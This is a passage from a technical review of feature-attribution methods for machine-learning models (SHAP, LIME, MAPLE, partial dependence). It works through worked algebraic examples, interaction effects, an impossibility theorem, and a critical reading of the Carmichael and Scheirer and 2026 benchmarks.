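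Nobody appears to have proved a general result for MAPLE's coefficients. Its weighting comes from SILO, which *Supervised Neighborhoods for Distributed Nonparametric Regression* (Bloniarz, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2016) proves consistent, meaning that its predictions converge to the true function as the data grow. Its feature selection comes from DStump, which under certain conditions finds the features that an additive model uses. Plumb and colleagues write that MAPLE "should inherit both of these properties", but offer no proof. Even a proof of consistency would cover only MAPLE's predictions, and a local fit can predict almost correctly at a point but have the wrong slope there. *Local Linear Forests* (2018), which also uses a random forest to weight a local linear regression, likewise estimates an average outcome at a point.

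### Which answers can be compared

The table shows the results for the example and, where one exists, the step that leads to the centered contributions of 2 and 3.

| Explainer and setting | Result for $a$, $b$ | Conversion to centered contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 3, 4 | Subtract each curve's average over the data |
| Marginal SHAP | 2, 3 | None needed |
| LIME without bins, samples around the input | 2, 4 | None from one explanation |
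| LIME without bins, samples around the data's mean, width 1 | 2, 2 | None from one explanation |
| LIME with quartile bins, normal features | 3.39, 1.14 | Multiply by 3/4, but this gives only the bin averages 2.54 and 0.86 |
| MAPLE | About 2 and somewhat under 4, if $a$ and $b$ are independent among the neighbors | None from one explanation |

For a purely additive model, partial dependence and marginal SHAP can be converted exactly into each other. To recover the contributions as written, 2 and 4, one has to add back the average of each effect. Carmichael and Scheirer can do this in their tests because they have the formula. The model's outputs alone don't determine these averages, since moving a constant from one effect to another leaves every output unchanged.

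The slopes of 2 and 4 match the written contributions only because of the numbers chosen, since $2b$ equals $b^2$ only at 0 and 2. Multiplying the slopes by the feature values, as Carmichael and Scheirer do, gives 2 and 8, which is correct for $a$ but twice the written contribution for $b$.

No other formula that uses only a feature's coefficient and value could fix the conversion. At $a = 1$, $b = 2$, LIME with samples around the input returns coefficients of 2 and 4 for both the example and the model $2a + 4b$, yet the centered contribution of $b$ is 3 in one and 8 in the other. Any such formula would give the same answer for both models, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. The constant term of LIME's linear fit does differ between the two models, but it is one number for the whole model and doesn't show which feature is responsible for the difference.

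Slopes from many inputs are another matter. The slope of $b^2$ is $2t$ at $b = t$, and adding up the slopes between 0 and 2 gives

$$\int_0^2 2t\,dt = 4,$$

the amount by which the effect rises over that range. Someone willing to run LIME along the whole range of a feature could rebuild its curve this way, up to a constant and with any sharp jumps smoothed out, and then center it. For a purely additive model, partial dependence gives the same curve without the smoothing.

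## What proofs show when features interact

The results for purely additive models rely on each feature having its own term, but in the model $F = 3ab$ the two features share one. Let $a$ and $b$ again be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and take the same input, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. The output is 6, but the formula doesn't show how much of it comes from $a$ and how much from $b$.

### Functional ANOVA

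Statisticians split such models into effects with the functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, an idea that goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define the effect of a set of features $S$ as

$$f_S(\mathbf{x}_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\mathbf{x}_S, \mathbf{X}_{\bar S})\bigr] - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(\mathbf{x}_T).$$

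The value function of marginal SHAP produces these same effects, so a feature's main effect is its partial dependence minus the average prediction.

If the features are independent, every effect averages zero and is uncorrelated with the others, so the variances of the effects add up to the variance of the predictions. For $3ab$, the average prediction is 0. Fixing $a = 1$ leaves $3b$, which also averages 0, so $a$ has no main effect, and neither does $b$. The interaction is $3ab$ itself, or 6 at this input, and it accounts for all the model's variance of 9.

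The split depends on the data as well as the formula. If $b$ had mean 1, fixing $a$ would leave an average of $3a$, so at this input $a$ would have a main effect of 3 and the interaction would be 3. Correlated features are harder to handle, because the effects defined this way still add up to the model but can be correlated with each other. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that averaging as if the features were independent preserves the simple version.

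Functional ANOVA therefore gives a definite value for the pair, but not for $a$ alone. An explainer that returns one number per feature needs a rule for dividing the 6 between the two features, and the model does not determine that rule.

### Sharing out a product

The explainers give four pairs of numbers for $3ab$:

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered partial dependence | 0 | 0 | Change in the average prediction when this feature is fixed at its value and the other varies |
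| Marginal SHAP | 3 | 3 | Change in the average prediction when this feature joins, averaged over both orders of arrival |
| LIME without bins, samples around the input | 6 | 3 | Change in the output per unit of this feature, near the input |
| The same LIME coefficient times the feature's value | 6 | 6 | Drop in the output if this feature alone became 0 |

All four rows are correct for what they measure, and they differ only because they use different definitions. Partial dependence is zero because a high $a$ raises the prediction for data points with positive $b$ and lowers it equally for those with negative $b$. The model uses both features even though both curves are flat.

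For marginal SHAP, the value function is 0 for the empty set and for either feature alone, and 6 for both. Whichever feature arrives second brings the whole 6, so each gets half. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that in a product of $d$ independent features with mean 0, each gets $1/d$ of the output, whatever its own value. An input of $a = 0.1$ and $b = 20$ would also give 3 and 3. The general formula, which Bordt and von Luxburg derive for any value function they consider, is

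$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d} f_{1 \dots d}.$$

Each feature keeps its main effect and gets an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

For the function $3ab$ at $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the slopes are $3b = 6$ for $a$ and $3a = 3$ for $b$, so LIME ranks $a$ first because $b$ has the larger value. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives 6 and 6, which sum to twice the output because the whole interaction is counted once for each feature.

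When LIME uses bins, its coefficients for the product depend on the kernel width, because the coefficient of $a$ contains the weighted average of $b$ and the width determines the weights. For additive models, the width cancels out of the coefficients. With normally distributed features and quartile bins, both of the product's coefficients are about 6.5 for a very narrow kernel and approach 0 as it widens.

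MAPLE has a different weakness because it selects features by the first split of each tree. Splitting the data on either $a$ or $b$ leaves an average output of 0 on both sides, so even with plenty of data, the two features may rank no higher than features the model doesn't use. MAPLE may then drop them, which would be real misattribution. If it keeps both, and the neighbors center on the input, its coefficients should be close to the slopes of 6 and 3.

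SHAP's equal shares also do not show whether the model is additive. At this input, the additive model $3a + 1.5b$ has the same output as the product, 6, and the same SHAP values, 3 and 3, but raising $a$ by 1 adds 3 to its output and 6 to the product's. Bordt and von Luxburg note that individual Shapley values cannot distinguish main effects from interactions, and that a feature can get zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign. For instance, $a$ gets $3 - 3 = 0$ in $3ab - 3ac$ at $a = 1$ and $b = c = 2$ if $c$ is also independent with mean 0.

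SHAP values for many inputs are more informative. In the additive model, every input with $a = 1$ has the same SHAP value for $a$, but in the product model that value is $1.5b$, so the points at $a = 1$ spread vertically in a plot of SHAP values against $a$.

### Main and total effects in a trained network

Tan and colleagues tested how explanations handle interactions in a neural network. They call a feature's own term in the formula its main effect. Its total effect adds the interactions that include it, which they average over the other features. Their four explanations all consist of one curve per feature:

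- partial dependence;
- gSHAP, which averages the SHAP values of all inputs that share a feature value;
- a distilled explanation, which is an additive model trained to imitate the network;
- a gradient explanation, which averages slope times feature value.

Their formula has ten independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two are unused, and the other eight each have a main effect. The formula also contains three interactions, $x_1x_2$, $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$ and $\sec(x_3x_5x_6)$. The main effect of $x_4$ is $\exp(-2x_4^2)$, and its total effect adds $1/(2|x_4|+1)$, which produces a sharp peak at zero. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, the main and total effects are the same, because their product averages zero when either one is fixed.

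Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 samples, trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, and plotted the first three explanations against the main and total effects. For $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, the curves looked much more like the total effects than the main effects. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, they looked the same as the main effects. Judged by eye, gSHAP came closest to the total effects. Tan and colleagues conclude that the methods allocate interactions slightly differently and that every allocation is valid.

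Functional ANOVA suggests another reading, because all three methods estimate the same curve when features are independent. Centered partial dependence is the ANOVA main effect by definition. Averaging SHAP values at a fixed $x_4$ leaves only that main effect, because the shares of the interactions average to zero. The best additive approximation of the network also consists of the main effects, because the interactions are uncorrelated with any additive model. Tan and colleagues' total effect is the same curve up to a constant. Their "main effect" differs because it is the term as written, which omits the part of $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$ that depends on $x_4$ alone. The gaps between the three curves must therefore be mostly estimation error, and gSHAP's slight lead is weak evidence for SHAP's way of dividing interactions among features.

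The curves also differ from the formula because the network itself makes mistakes. On a version without interactions, the same kind of network had a typical error of 0.14, and one with a single layer of eight units had 0.46. An additive model trained directly on the data had 0.02. The partial dependence curves for the two networks differed from each other. Their errors were 0.12 and 0.46, close to those of the networks, as they should be if the curves are faithful explanations.

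Tan and colleagues then used five real datasets, where no formula is available, and scored each explanation by how well its curves predicted the actual outcomes. The distilled explanations usually did best. These are the typical errors on two of the datasets, where lower is better:

| | Bicycle rentals | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0.38 | 1.91 |
| Distilled, one curve per feature | 0.98 | 2.35 |
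| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 4.31 |
| gSHAP | 1.02 | 5.10 |
| Gradient explanation | 1.25 | 6.04 |
| Distilled, with pairs of features | 0.60 | 2.13 |

On the rental data, even the best set of single-feature curves has more than twice the network's error, and adding feature pairs closes most of the gap. The network evidently relies on interactions there. On the pneumonia and credit records, adding pairs makes almost no difference.

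These scores measure how accurately the explanations predict outcomes, not how faithfully they match the network's outputs. The distilled explanations also have an advantage because Tan and colleagues trained them to predict. Individual SHAP values scored 0.37 on the rental data, about the same as the network. But they sum to the network's output by construction, so that score doesn't show whether the value for any one feature is right.

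### How often explanations contain interactions

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, use a random forest that predicts a 96% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class on the Titanic. They explain the prediction with Break Down, which fixes features one at a time in a chosen order and records each change in the average prediction. Second class lowers the boy's chance by 7 percentage points when class comes before age, but raises it by 48 when class comes after age. Marginal SHAP values would average over such orders. Their extended method, iBreakDown, identifies pairs of features whose joint change differs from the sum of their separate changes, and it attributes 53.5 points to age and class together.

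For the same boy, LIME gives age −0.16 and SHAP gives it 0.41. Gosiewska and Biecek again suspect an interaction, but this is weaker evidence than the reversal in Break Down because LIME and SHAP can differ in sign even on a purely additive model. For the effect $b^2$ at $b = 0.7$, LIME's coefficient with quartile bins is 1.14, while the centered contribution is −0.51.

The paper measured how common interactions are by running iBreakDown on 50 inputs from each of 28 datasets, with four models per dataset, for a total of 5,600 explanations. It reports that about 71% of the explanations contain interactions, but its own counts give only 36%. By model, the counts give 51% for random forests, 46% for boosted trees of depth 3, 33% for depth 2 and 15% for depth 1.

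A boosted model with trees of depth 1 is additive, so it should have no interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek blame correlations in the data for the ones detected. Another possible cause is the scale, because such a classifier is additive in log-odds but not in probability. Either way, some of the interactions found in the other models may be false alarms too. The counts also don't show how large the interactions are. Interactions are common enough that a user can't assume a model is additive, but the benchmark doesn't support the claim that most explanations contain them.

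### The impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict how a model's output would change if a feature changed a little. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing for this purpose.

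The first of the theorem's three premises is that the explainer is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom, so SHAP meets both conditions. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input, also meets them. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work.

The second premise is that the class of possible models is moderately rich. This means we can change a model's behavior near the input and compensate elsewhere, so that the attribution stays the same. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. For example, if $b$ has mean 0 and its linear effect has a SHAP value of 3 at $b = 2$, the slope must be 1.5.

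The third premise is that the user is asking how the model behaves near the input, such as whether the output would rise with $b$ or whether it depends on $b$ there at all.

A purely additive example shows why the conclusion follows. At $b = 2$, marginal SHAP gives 3 for the effect $b^2$, as before, and also for the effect $3b - b^2$, which equals 2 at that point and averages −1. But the slope is 4 for the first and −1 for the second, so a small increase in $b$ raises one output and lowers the other. If a user's rule for turning attributions into answers outputs "rises" with probability $p$ when it receives a 3, it is right about the first model with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1 - p$, the same as guessing "rises" at random with probability $p$.

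This worst-case result shows that a SHAP value alone guarantees nothing about local behavior, but it doesn't establish how often the inference fails for models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a setting in which the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. The 3 is still the correct difference between the effect at this input and its average, and a user who wants that difference can rely on it.

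The theorem doesn't apply to slopes because they are not complete, and for small enough changes they answer the user's question directly. It doesn't apply to LIME either, because LIME is not both complete and linear, but LIME can still give the slope at the wrong place. Partial dependence at a single value has the same limitation as SHAP in this example, but the whole curve shows whether the effect is rising or falling.

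Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on inputs near the one in question. They prove that this works with enough runs. In the example, increasing $b$ from 2 to 2.1 raises $b^2$ from 4 to 4.41 but lowers $3b - b^2$ from 2 to 1.89, which is enough to distinguish the two functions.

### Reporting the interactions

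A single number per feature can lose information, so Bordt and von Luxburg propose $n$-Shapley values, which give an attribution to every group of up to $n$ features. With $n = 1$ they are ordinary Shapley values, and with $n$ equal to the number of features they are the full list of effects. For $3ab$, the values with $n = 2$ are 0 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 6 for the pair. For $3a + 1.5b$, they are 3, 3 and 0, so the two models no longer look alike.

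Two other measures, the Shapley Taylor and Faith-Shap interaction indices, equal $n$-Shapley values when the model has no interactions among more than $n$ features and the value function is that of marginal SHAP. When the model has larger interactions, $n$-Shapley values spread their effects across smaller groups of features, as ordinary Shapley values do. This matters in practice because Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features.

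Adding interaction terms to an explanation does not get around the impossibility theorem. The effects $b^2$ and $3b - b^2$ contain no interactions, so $n$-Shapley values of any order still give 3 for both. Reporting interactions shows which features act together, but not which way the output moves near an input.

The number of terms grows quickly. With 20 features, there are 210 terms for single features and pairs, and more than a million for groups of all sizes. The direct method of computing $n$-Shapley values evaluates the value function for every subset of features.

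Interactions among larger groups of features are also harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on functions of ten features that follow a checkerboard pattern in some of them, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples to estimate the value function. With enough samples, they could precisely estimate an interaction among three features. They could reliably detect an interaction among seven, but estimating it precisely would have required prohibitively many samples. Using too few samples also produced spurious effects for smaller groups of features, and a user could easily mistake these estimation errors for the model's behavior.

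People must also be able to read the result. Tan and colleagues showed 24 people with some training in machine learning an explanation of the bicycle-rental network. Some saw five additive curves, and the others saw a decision tree, which can show interactions. Of those who saw the curves, 45% ranked all five features correctly and 33% found an error in the data. Of those who saw the tree, none ranked all five correctly and 8% found the error. The groups were small, and nobody saw additive curves together with plots for pairs of features, which might be easier to read than a tree.

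## A test on 2,000 formulas and on trained additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (begun 2021, revised 2023) ran an experiment large enough to check the algebra's predictions of how each explainer should perform on a model whose terms are known. They applied partial dependence, LIME, MAPLE, Kernel SHAP (the marginal version) and SHAPR (the conditional version) to 2,000 random formulas, then to additive models trained on four real datasets. They give a "nuanced 'no'" to the question of whether such explainers can explain additive models. SHAP did far better than the rest, and every explainer got worse as the formulas grew. But part of the error, and possibly most of it for some explainers, comes from how they scored the explanations.

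### Random formulas

A program generated the formulas, each with between 2 and 1,024 features, of which up to 95% were unused. Each used feature had a main effect, which was either the feature itself or the feature transformed by functions such as a square, a logarithm or an exponential. The program then added interactions, each of which multiplied or divided two or three randomly chosen features or took their minimum or maximum. The number of interactions ranged from zero to half the number of used features.

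The inputs were independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, with $500\sqrt{d}$ rows for $d$ features, or 1,000 rows for 4 features and 16,000 for 1,024. Because the features are independent, correlation can't explain any of the errors on the formulas, and marginal and conditional SHAP should return the same values.

Carmichael and Scheirer mostly kept the explainers' default settings and let each explainer report as many features as it could. LIME used 5,000 samples and no bins. MAPLE used a forest of 200 trees. For partial dependence, they computed each feature's curve at 100 points and interpolated between them to get the curve's height at the input's value. For SHAP, they reduced the background data to 100 points with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows and replaces each group with its average.

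### Matching explanations to effects

All five explainers return one number per feature, but a formula may contain a term that involves several features. To compare explanations with formulas, Carmichael and Scheirer wrote an algorithm called MatchEffects, which links each effect in the formula to every part of the explanation that shares a feature with it. Everything connected by these links, directly or indirectly, forms a group. The test compares the sum of the true contributions in each group with the sum of the explained ones. If the formula and the explanation list exactly the same effects within a group, the algorithm compares those effects one by one instead.

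Take $F = 3ab + c^2$ at $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 2$, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The true contributions of $3ab$ and $c^2$ are 6 and 4. The term $3ab$ contains both $a$ and $b$, so these form one group, and $c$ forms another. Marginal SHAP gives 3 to each feature, so the group sums are 6 and 3. Carmichael and Scheirer add back the average of the true contributions in each group, which is 0 for $3ab$ and 1 for $c^2$. The corrected sums are 6 and 4, so SHAP gets a perfect score.

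An explainer that gave 100 to $a$ and −94 to $b$ would also get a perfect score, because the comparison uses only the sum for the group. It doesn't measure how an explainer divides an interaction among its features. This is reasonable, since the formula doesn't determine that division, but it makes a good score on a model with interactions weaker evidence than a good score on a purely additive one.

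In the extreme case, an explanation could assign the entire output to all the features together. MatchEffects would then put everything in one group, and the totals would agree. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a second score, the MaIoU (mean average intersection over union), which measures how closely the features match within the groups. Each link's score is the number of features that its two sides share, divided by the number that appear on either side. The MaIoU averages these scores within each group, then across groups. For $3ab + c^2$ and an explainer with one number per feature, the links from $3ab$ to $a$ and to $b$ each score ½, the link for $c$ scores 1, and the MaIoU is 0.75. The explanation that combines all the features scores 0.5. The MaIoU depends only on which features the explanation lists, so it would not reveal the 100 and −94 either.

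Groups can also merge. If a formula contains both $ab$ and $bc$, all three features end up in one group. Carmichael and Scheirer limited the number of interactions to keep groups separate, but the limit is loose for large formulas. When there are half as many three-feature interactions as used features, about three quarters of the used features fall into a single group, according to a rough calculation from random graph theory, so the test mostly compares one total with another for those formulas.

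### Why exact SHAP must get a perfect score

The Shapley axioms imply that exact marginal SHAP makes no errors in this test. Suppose the model is a sum of parts $F_g$, one for each group $G_g$, and no two groups share a feature. The value function of marginal SHAP is an average of the model's outputs, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$v(S) = \sum_g v_g(S), \qquad v_g(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F_g(\mathbf{x}_{S \cap G_g}, \mathbf{X}_{G_g \setminus S})\bigr].$$

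By linearity, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its values under each $v_g$. By the null player axiom, it gets zero from every part that does not contain it. By efficiency, the values within a group add up to

$$\sum_{i \in G_g} \phi_i = F_g(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbb{E}[F_g].$$

Adding back $\mathbb{E}[F_g]$ gives $F_g(\mathbf{x})$, the group's true contribution. The derivation holds for dependent features and for interactions of any order.

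Exact Shapley values would score perfectly on every formula in this test, so any error SHAP makes here must come from estimating those values, from using different averages in the two steps, or from the software, rather than from the way Shapley values assign credit. SHAP also has an advantage over the other explainers, because Carmichael and Scheirer defined a contribution in a way that SHAP, after their correction, satisfies by design.

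### Results on the formulas

They discarded 16 of the 2,000 formulas because these produced numbers that were not real. No explainer managed all of the others.

| Explainer | Formulas explained | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 91% | About 18 hours |
| Partial dependence | 82% | 6 days |
| MAPLE | 80% | Over the two-week limit |
| SHAPR | 40% | Over the two-week limit |
| LIME | 39% | About 6 hours |

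MAPLE and SHAPR ran out of time or memory. LIME failed mainly because it fed the formulas invalid inputs. It samples from a bell curve, which has no lower limit, so it will eventually put a negative number into a logarithm or square root. When the program picks a function of one variable, it picks one of these two about 27% of the time. A formula with ten such functions therefore has about a 96% chance of containing at least one logarithm or square root, although some are harmless because they apply to a quantity that is always positive.

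Carmichael and Scheirer count a failure to explain a valid input as a limitation of the explainer, which is fair to users. But the average errors are hard to compare, because each explainer's average covers a different set of formulas. LIME seems to improve as the number of features rises, but they point out that it succeeded only on the easier large formulas. SHAP still leads despite this problem, since it explained more formulas than any other explainer, and presumably harder ones, but the order of the other four is less certain.

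They treated the contributions for each input as the coordinates of a vector and measured error in two ways. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the true vector and the explainer's. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them, and is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite.

The two measures can disagree completely. For $3ab + c^2$ at the same input, the exact slopes are 6, 3 and 4. Multiplying each by its feature's value, as the test does for LIME and MAPLE, gives 6, 6 and 8. The group sums are then 12 and 8, but the true effects are 6 and 4. The cosine distance is 0 because both sums are double the true effects, while the Euclidean distance is 7.2. On the formulas, whether LIME or MAPLE ranked higher depended on the measure.

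By both measures, errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. Part of the growth in Euclidean distance comes from having more contributions to compare. If every contribution is off by the same amount, 100 times as many contributions give 10 times the distance. Cosine distance doesn't have this problem, and it also rose.

Exact SHAP values would have no error at any size, so the growth in SHAP's error needs another explanation. One source is sampling, because Kernel SHAP can test only a tiny fraction of the subsets when there are hundreds of features, and its linear regression no longer fits perfectly once features interact.

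The 100 background points are another likely source of error. With 1,024 features, each point is the average of about 160 rows, and the average of 160 values between −1 and 1 is close to 0. The effect $x^2$ therefore averages almost 0 over the background points, but ⅓ over the original rows. Carmichael and Scheirer write that they estimated the averages they add back from "the same data" as SHAP's, which could mean the rows or the 100 points. If it means the rows, the estimated effect of every squared feature is about ⅓ too high. This offset would become more common as the number of features grows, and using the same points for SHAP and for the averages would remove it.

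One of their own examples supports the idea that something other than credit assignment went wrong. They plot SHAP's errors for

$$x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1},$$

where all the terms belong to one group. The corrected SHAP values should add up to the output exactly, and the software enforces this even when it samples subsets. Yet the average Euclidean distance was 2.54 and the average cosine distance 0.492. When there is only one number to compare, the cosine distance is 0 if the signs agree and 2 if they don't. If the average is taken over inputs, SHAP's total therefore had the wrong sign for about a quarter of them.

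Mismatched averages could explain only part of this. The term $x_4/x_1$ has no finite average when $x_1$ can come arbitrarily close to 0, so the average over the rows depends on the few smallest values of $x_1$, which k-means smooths away. But a mismatch of averages would be the same for every input, and Carmichael and Scheirer report that the error grows steeply as one of the features approaches 0. Errors in the software or in the calculation of the true contributions may also play a part.

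SHAPR handled interactions much worse than SHAP, which surprised the researchers. The features were independent, so SHAPR was modeling a dependence that did not exist, and the gap has to come from estimation error.

### Results on trained models

Carmichael and Scheirer then trained models on four datasets. Boston contains house prices, COMPAS contains criminal records and risk scores, FICO contains applications for home-equity loans, and MNIST contains images of handwritten digits. They used only the digits 0, 1, 5 and 8 from MNIST and shrank the images to 12 by 10 pixels. For each of the other three datasets, they trained a GAM and a neural network built as a sum of small networks, and gave both the same randomly chosen effects. They trained on all the data because they were studying what the model computes, not how well it generalizes. The table shows the average cosine distances.

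| Dataset and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston, network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO, GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO, network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
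| MNIST, network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

The dashes mark datasets with categorical features, which their version of SHAPR did not support.

SHAP's near-zero errors are expected from the axioms, and they confirm that Kernel SHAP can estimate these sums accurately for models with a modest number of features. Its larger error on MNIST is consistent with this. The first layer of that network processes non-overlapping pairs of pixels, so its 120 pixels form 60 groups of two, which is why every explainer has a MaIoU of exactly 0.5 there. With 120 features that interact in pairs, Kernel SHAP has to estimate from a small sample of subsets, so some error is unavoidable.

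The paper doesn't say whether the explainers received probabilities or log-odds, but SHAP probably received log-odds. FICO is a yes-or-no prediction, so its models are additive only in log-odds. If SHAP had explained probabilities, its values would have been in different units from the true contributions, and its error of 0.003 would have been very hard to achieve. LIME's software normally expects probabilities from a classifier. If LIME received them here, part of its error on FICO is a difference of scale.

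### Was partial dependence centered?

Partial dependence performs badly in the table, although it recovers the shape of every curve for a purely additive model. The Boston models are close to purely additive. The dataset has 13 features, and every explainer except MAPLE has a MaIoU of 0.979. That score results if 11 features have only main effects and the other two also interact with each other, because $(11 + 0.75)/12 = 0.979$. For 11 of the 12 groups, a centered partial dependence curve with the true average added back would then match the true effect, apart from small interpolation errors. A cosine distance of 0.340 is far too large for such a close match.

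The likely reason is that Carmichael and Scheirer did not center the curves. They describe corrections for LIME and SHAP but none for partial dependence, and they write that the local explanation is the interpolated curve itself. The height at each point would then still include the curve's offset.

A small example shows how large an error this can cause. Take $10 + 2a + b^2$ at $a = -1$ and $b = 2$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The true contributions are −2 and 4, but the partial dependence values are 9 and 14, because each includes the constant and the average of the other effect. The cosine distance is 0.49 even though both curves have exactly the right shape, and the contribution of $a$ seems to have the wrong sign. Carmichael and Scheirer rescaled the data before training, which probably made the offsets smaller than in this example. Rescaling would remove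 them only if every effect also averaged zero.

They themselves noticed that some of the explained curves for RAD, an index of access to highways in the Boston data, follow the true curve but sit above or below it. They object that these offsets change the ranking of features, which many tools display. This matters to someone who reads heights as contributions. But subtracting an average removes the offsets, so they reflect a difference in definition, and the table is weak evidence on whether partial dependence recovers the effects of these models.

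Centering would not help with pure interactions. In $3ab + c^2$, the centered curves for $a$ and $b$ are both flat, so they sum to 0 even at a point where the product term contributes 6. Some of the error on MNIST must come from this, since all effects there are pairwise.

### LIME, MAPLE and feature B

A similar mismatch affects LIME and MAPLE because the test scores them on slope times feature value, which differs from the feature's contribution for almost any curved effect. The table can't show how much of their error would remain if the test compared their slopes with the model's slopes.

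For LIME, some would remain, because it also measures the slope in the wrong place. If Carmichael and Scheirer kept the software's default width of $0.75\sqrt{d}$, it was 2.7 standard deviations for 13 features. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, the weighted samples would then center on a point only 12% of the way from the data's mean to the input, and LIME would fit nearly the same line for every house in the Boston data. The fit becomes less local as the number of features grows, because the default width grows with it.

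This may explain why LIME did much better on the networks than on the GAMs. A single line for all inputs fits a nearly straight curve well, but each main effect in the GAMs had 25 spline terms, so its curve could bend many times. Carmichael and Scheirer write that all explainers did worse on the GAMs, but on Boston, SHAPR did better on the GAM (0.111) than on the network (0.209).

MAPLE has an additional handicap because it drops features. Its MaIoU on Boston is 0.214, against 0.979 for the other explainers, because its explanations contained so few features. Changing units cannot recover the contribution of a feature that the model uses but MAPLE leaves out.

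The study's most troubling example is a feature of the Boston data called B. The dataset's creators computed it from the proportion of Black residents in a town, $B'$, as $1000(B' - 0.63)^2$. The trained network used this feature to predict house prices, and a user checking the network for discrimination would want to know how. Carmichael and Scheirer compared each explainer's values for B with the network's own curve and divided the typical error by the interquartile range of the true contributions (the spread of their middle half). The resulting errors were 0.129 for SHAP, 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE. MAPLE did not detect the effect, LIME found little more than its average, and SHAPR's values were very noisy.

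MAPLE's failure looks like real misattribution, because an explanation that omits B suggests that the network ignores it. LIME's and SHAPR's errors are harder to classify, because LIME reports a slope times a value, and SHAPR measures a different quantity when features are correlated, as they are in this dataset. A user who took any of the three at face value would still be misled. SHAP's curve accurately shows what the network does with B, but users cannot read the effect of the proportion of Black residents directly from it, because B is 40 both for towns where 43% of residents are Black and for towns where 83% are.

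Carmichael and Scheirer also looked at each explainer's worst explanation, reasoning that it limits the explainer's usefulness when the stakes are high. For the Boston GAM, SHAP's worst explanation was still good, but partial dependence, LIME and SHAPR gave several effects the wrong sign. On MNIST, every explainer gave at least a few contributions the wrong sign, partial dependence most often, and SHAP's worst explanation also exaggerated some contributions. Since sums within a pair of pixels should be exact, the sign errors show that estimation error can mislead a reader even when the average error is only 0.049.

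### Predicting well and explaining well

The sum of an explanation's contributions can be used to predict the model's output. Carmichael and Scheirer used a rank correlation to test whether explainers that predict the output accurately also explain it faithfully. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Dataset | GAM | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.995 | 0.351 |
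| COMPAS | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| FICO | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| MNIST | – | 0.410 |

They conclude that accurate prediction does not guarantee a faithful explanation, which Plumb and colleagues had already shown with their all-zero explanation.

The correlations are weak evidence of how often explainers' predictive accuracy and faithfulness diverge. Four of the seven are 0.8 or higher, so accurate predictors were often also the more faithful explainers. On COMPAS and FICO, however, the calculation seems to rank only four explainers, and a random order of four reaches 0.8 one time in six. SHAP also raises the correlation, because its values sum to the output by construction and it ranks first on faithfulness for the reasons above.

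### A 2026 test with a different truth

In their 2026 benchmark, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues based the ground truth on changes to the input instead of terms in a formula, which produces a very different ranking.

For tables of data, they gave each of three features 101 possible values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They labeled an input "yes" if

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6,$$

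and trained a network with three layers of 128 units on about 4 million samples. The true importance of a feature is the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one step. This needs no baseline, and the altered input is always one that could have appeared in training, which answers the complaint about strange inputs.

But the change over a step of 0.01 is practically a slope, which explains the scores. A similarity of 1 means that an explainer divides importance among the features in exactly the true proportions.

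| Method | Similarity | What it measures in this setup |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | Slope at the input |
| LORE | 0.784 | Importance in rules learned around the input |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | Change from an input of all zeros |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | Change from an input of all zeros |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 | Change from an input of all zeros |
| LIME | 0.560 | Effect of replacing features with zero |

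The gradient is the slope itself, so its score mainly shows that a small step approximates a slope. The four methods that compare the input with zeros all score between 0.56 and 0.64.

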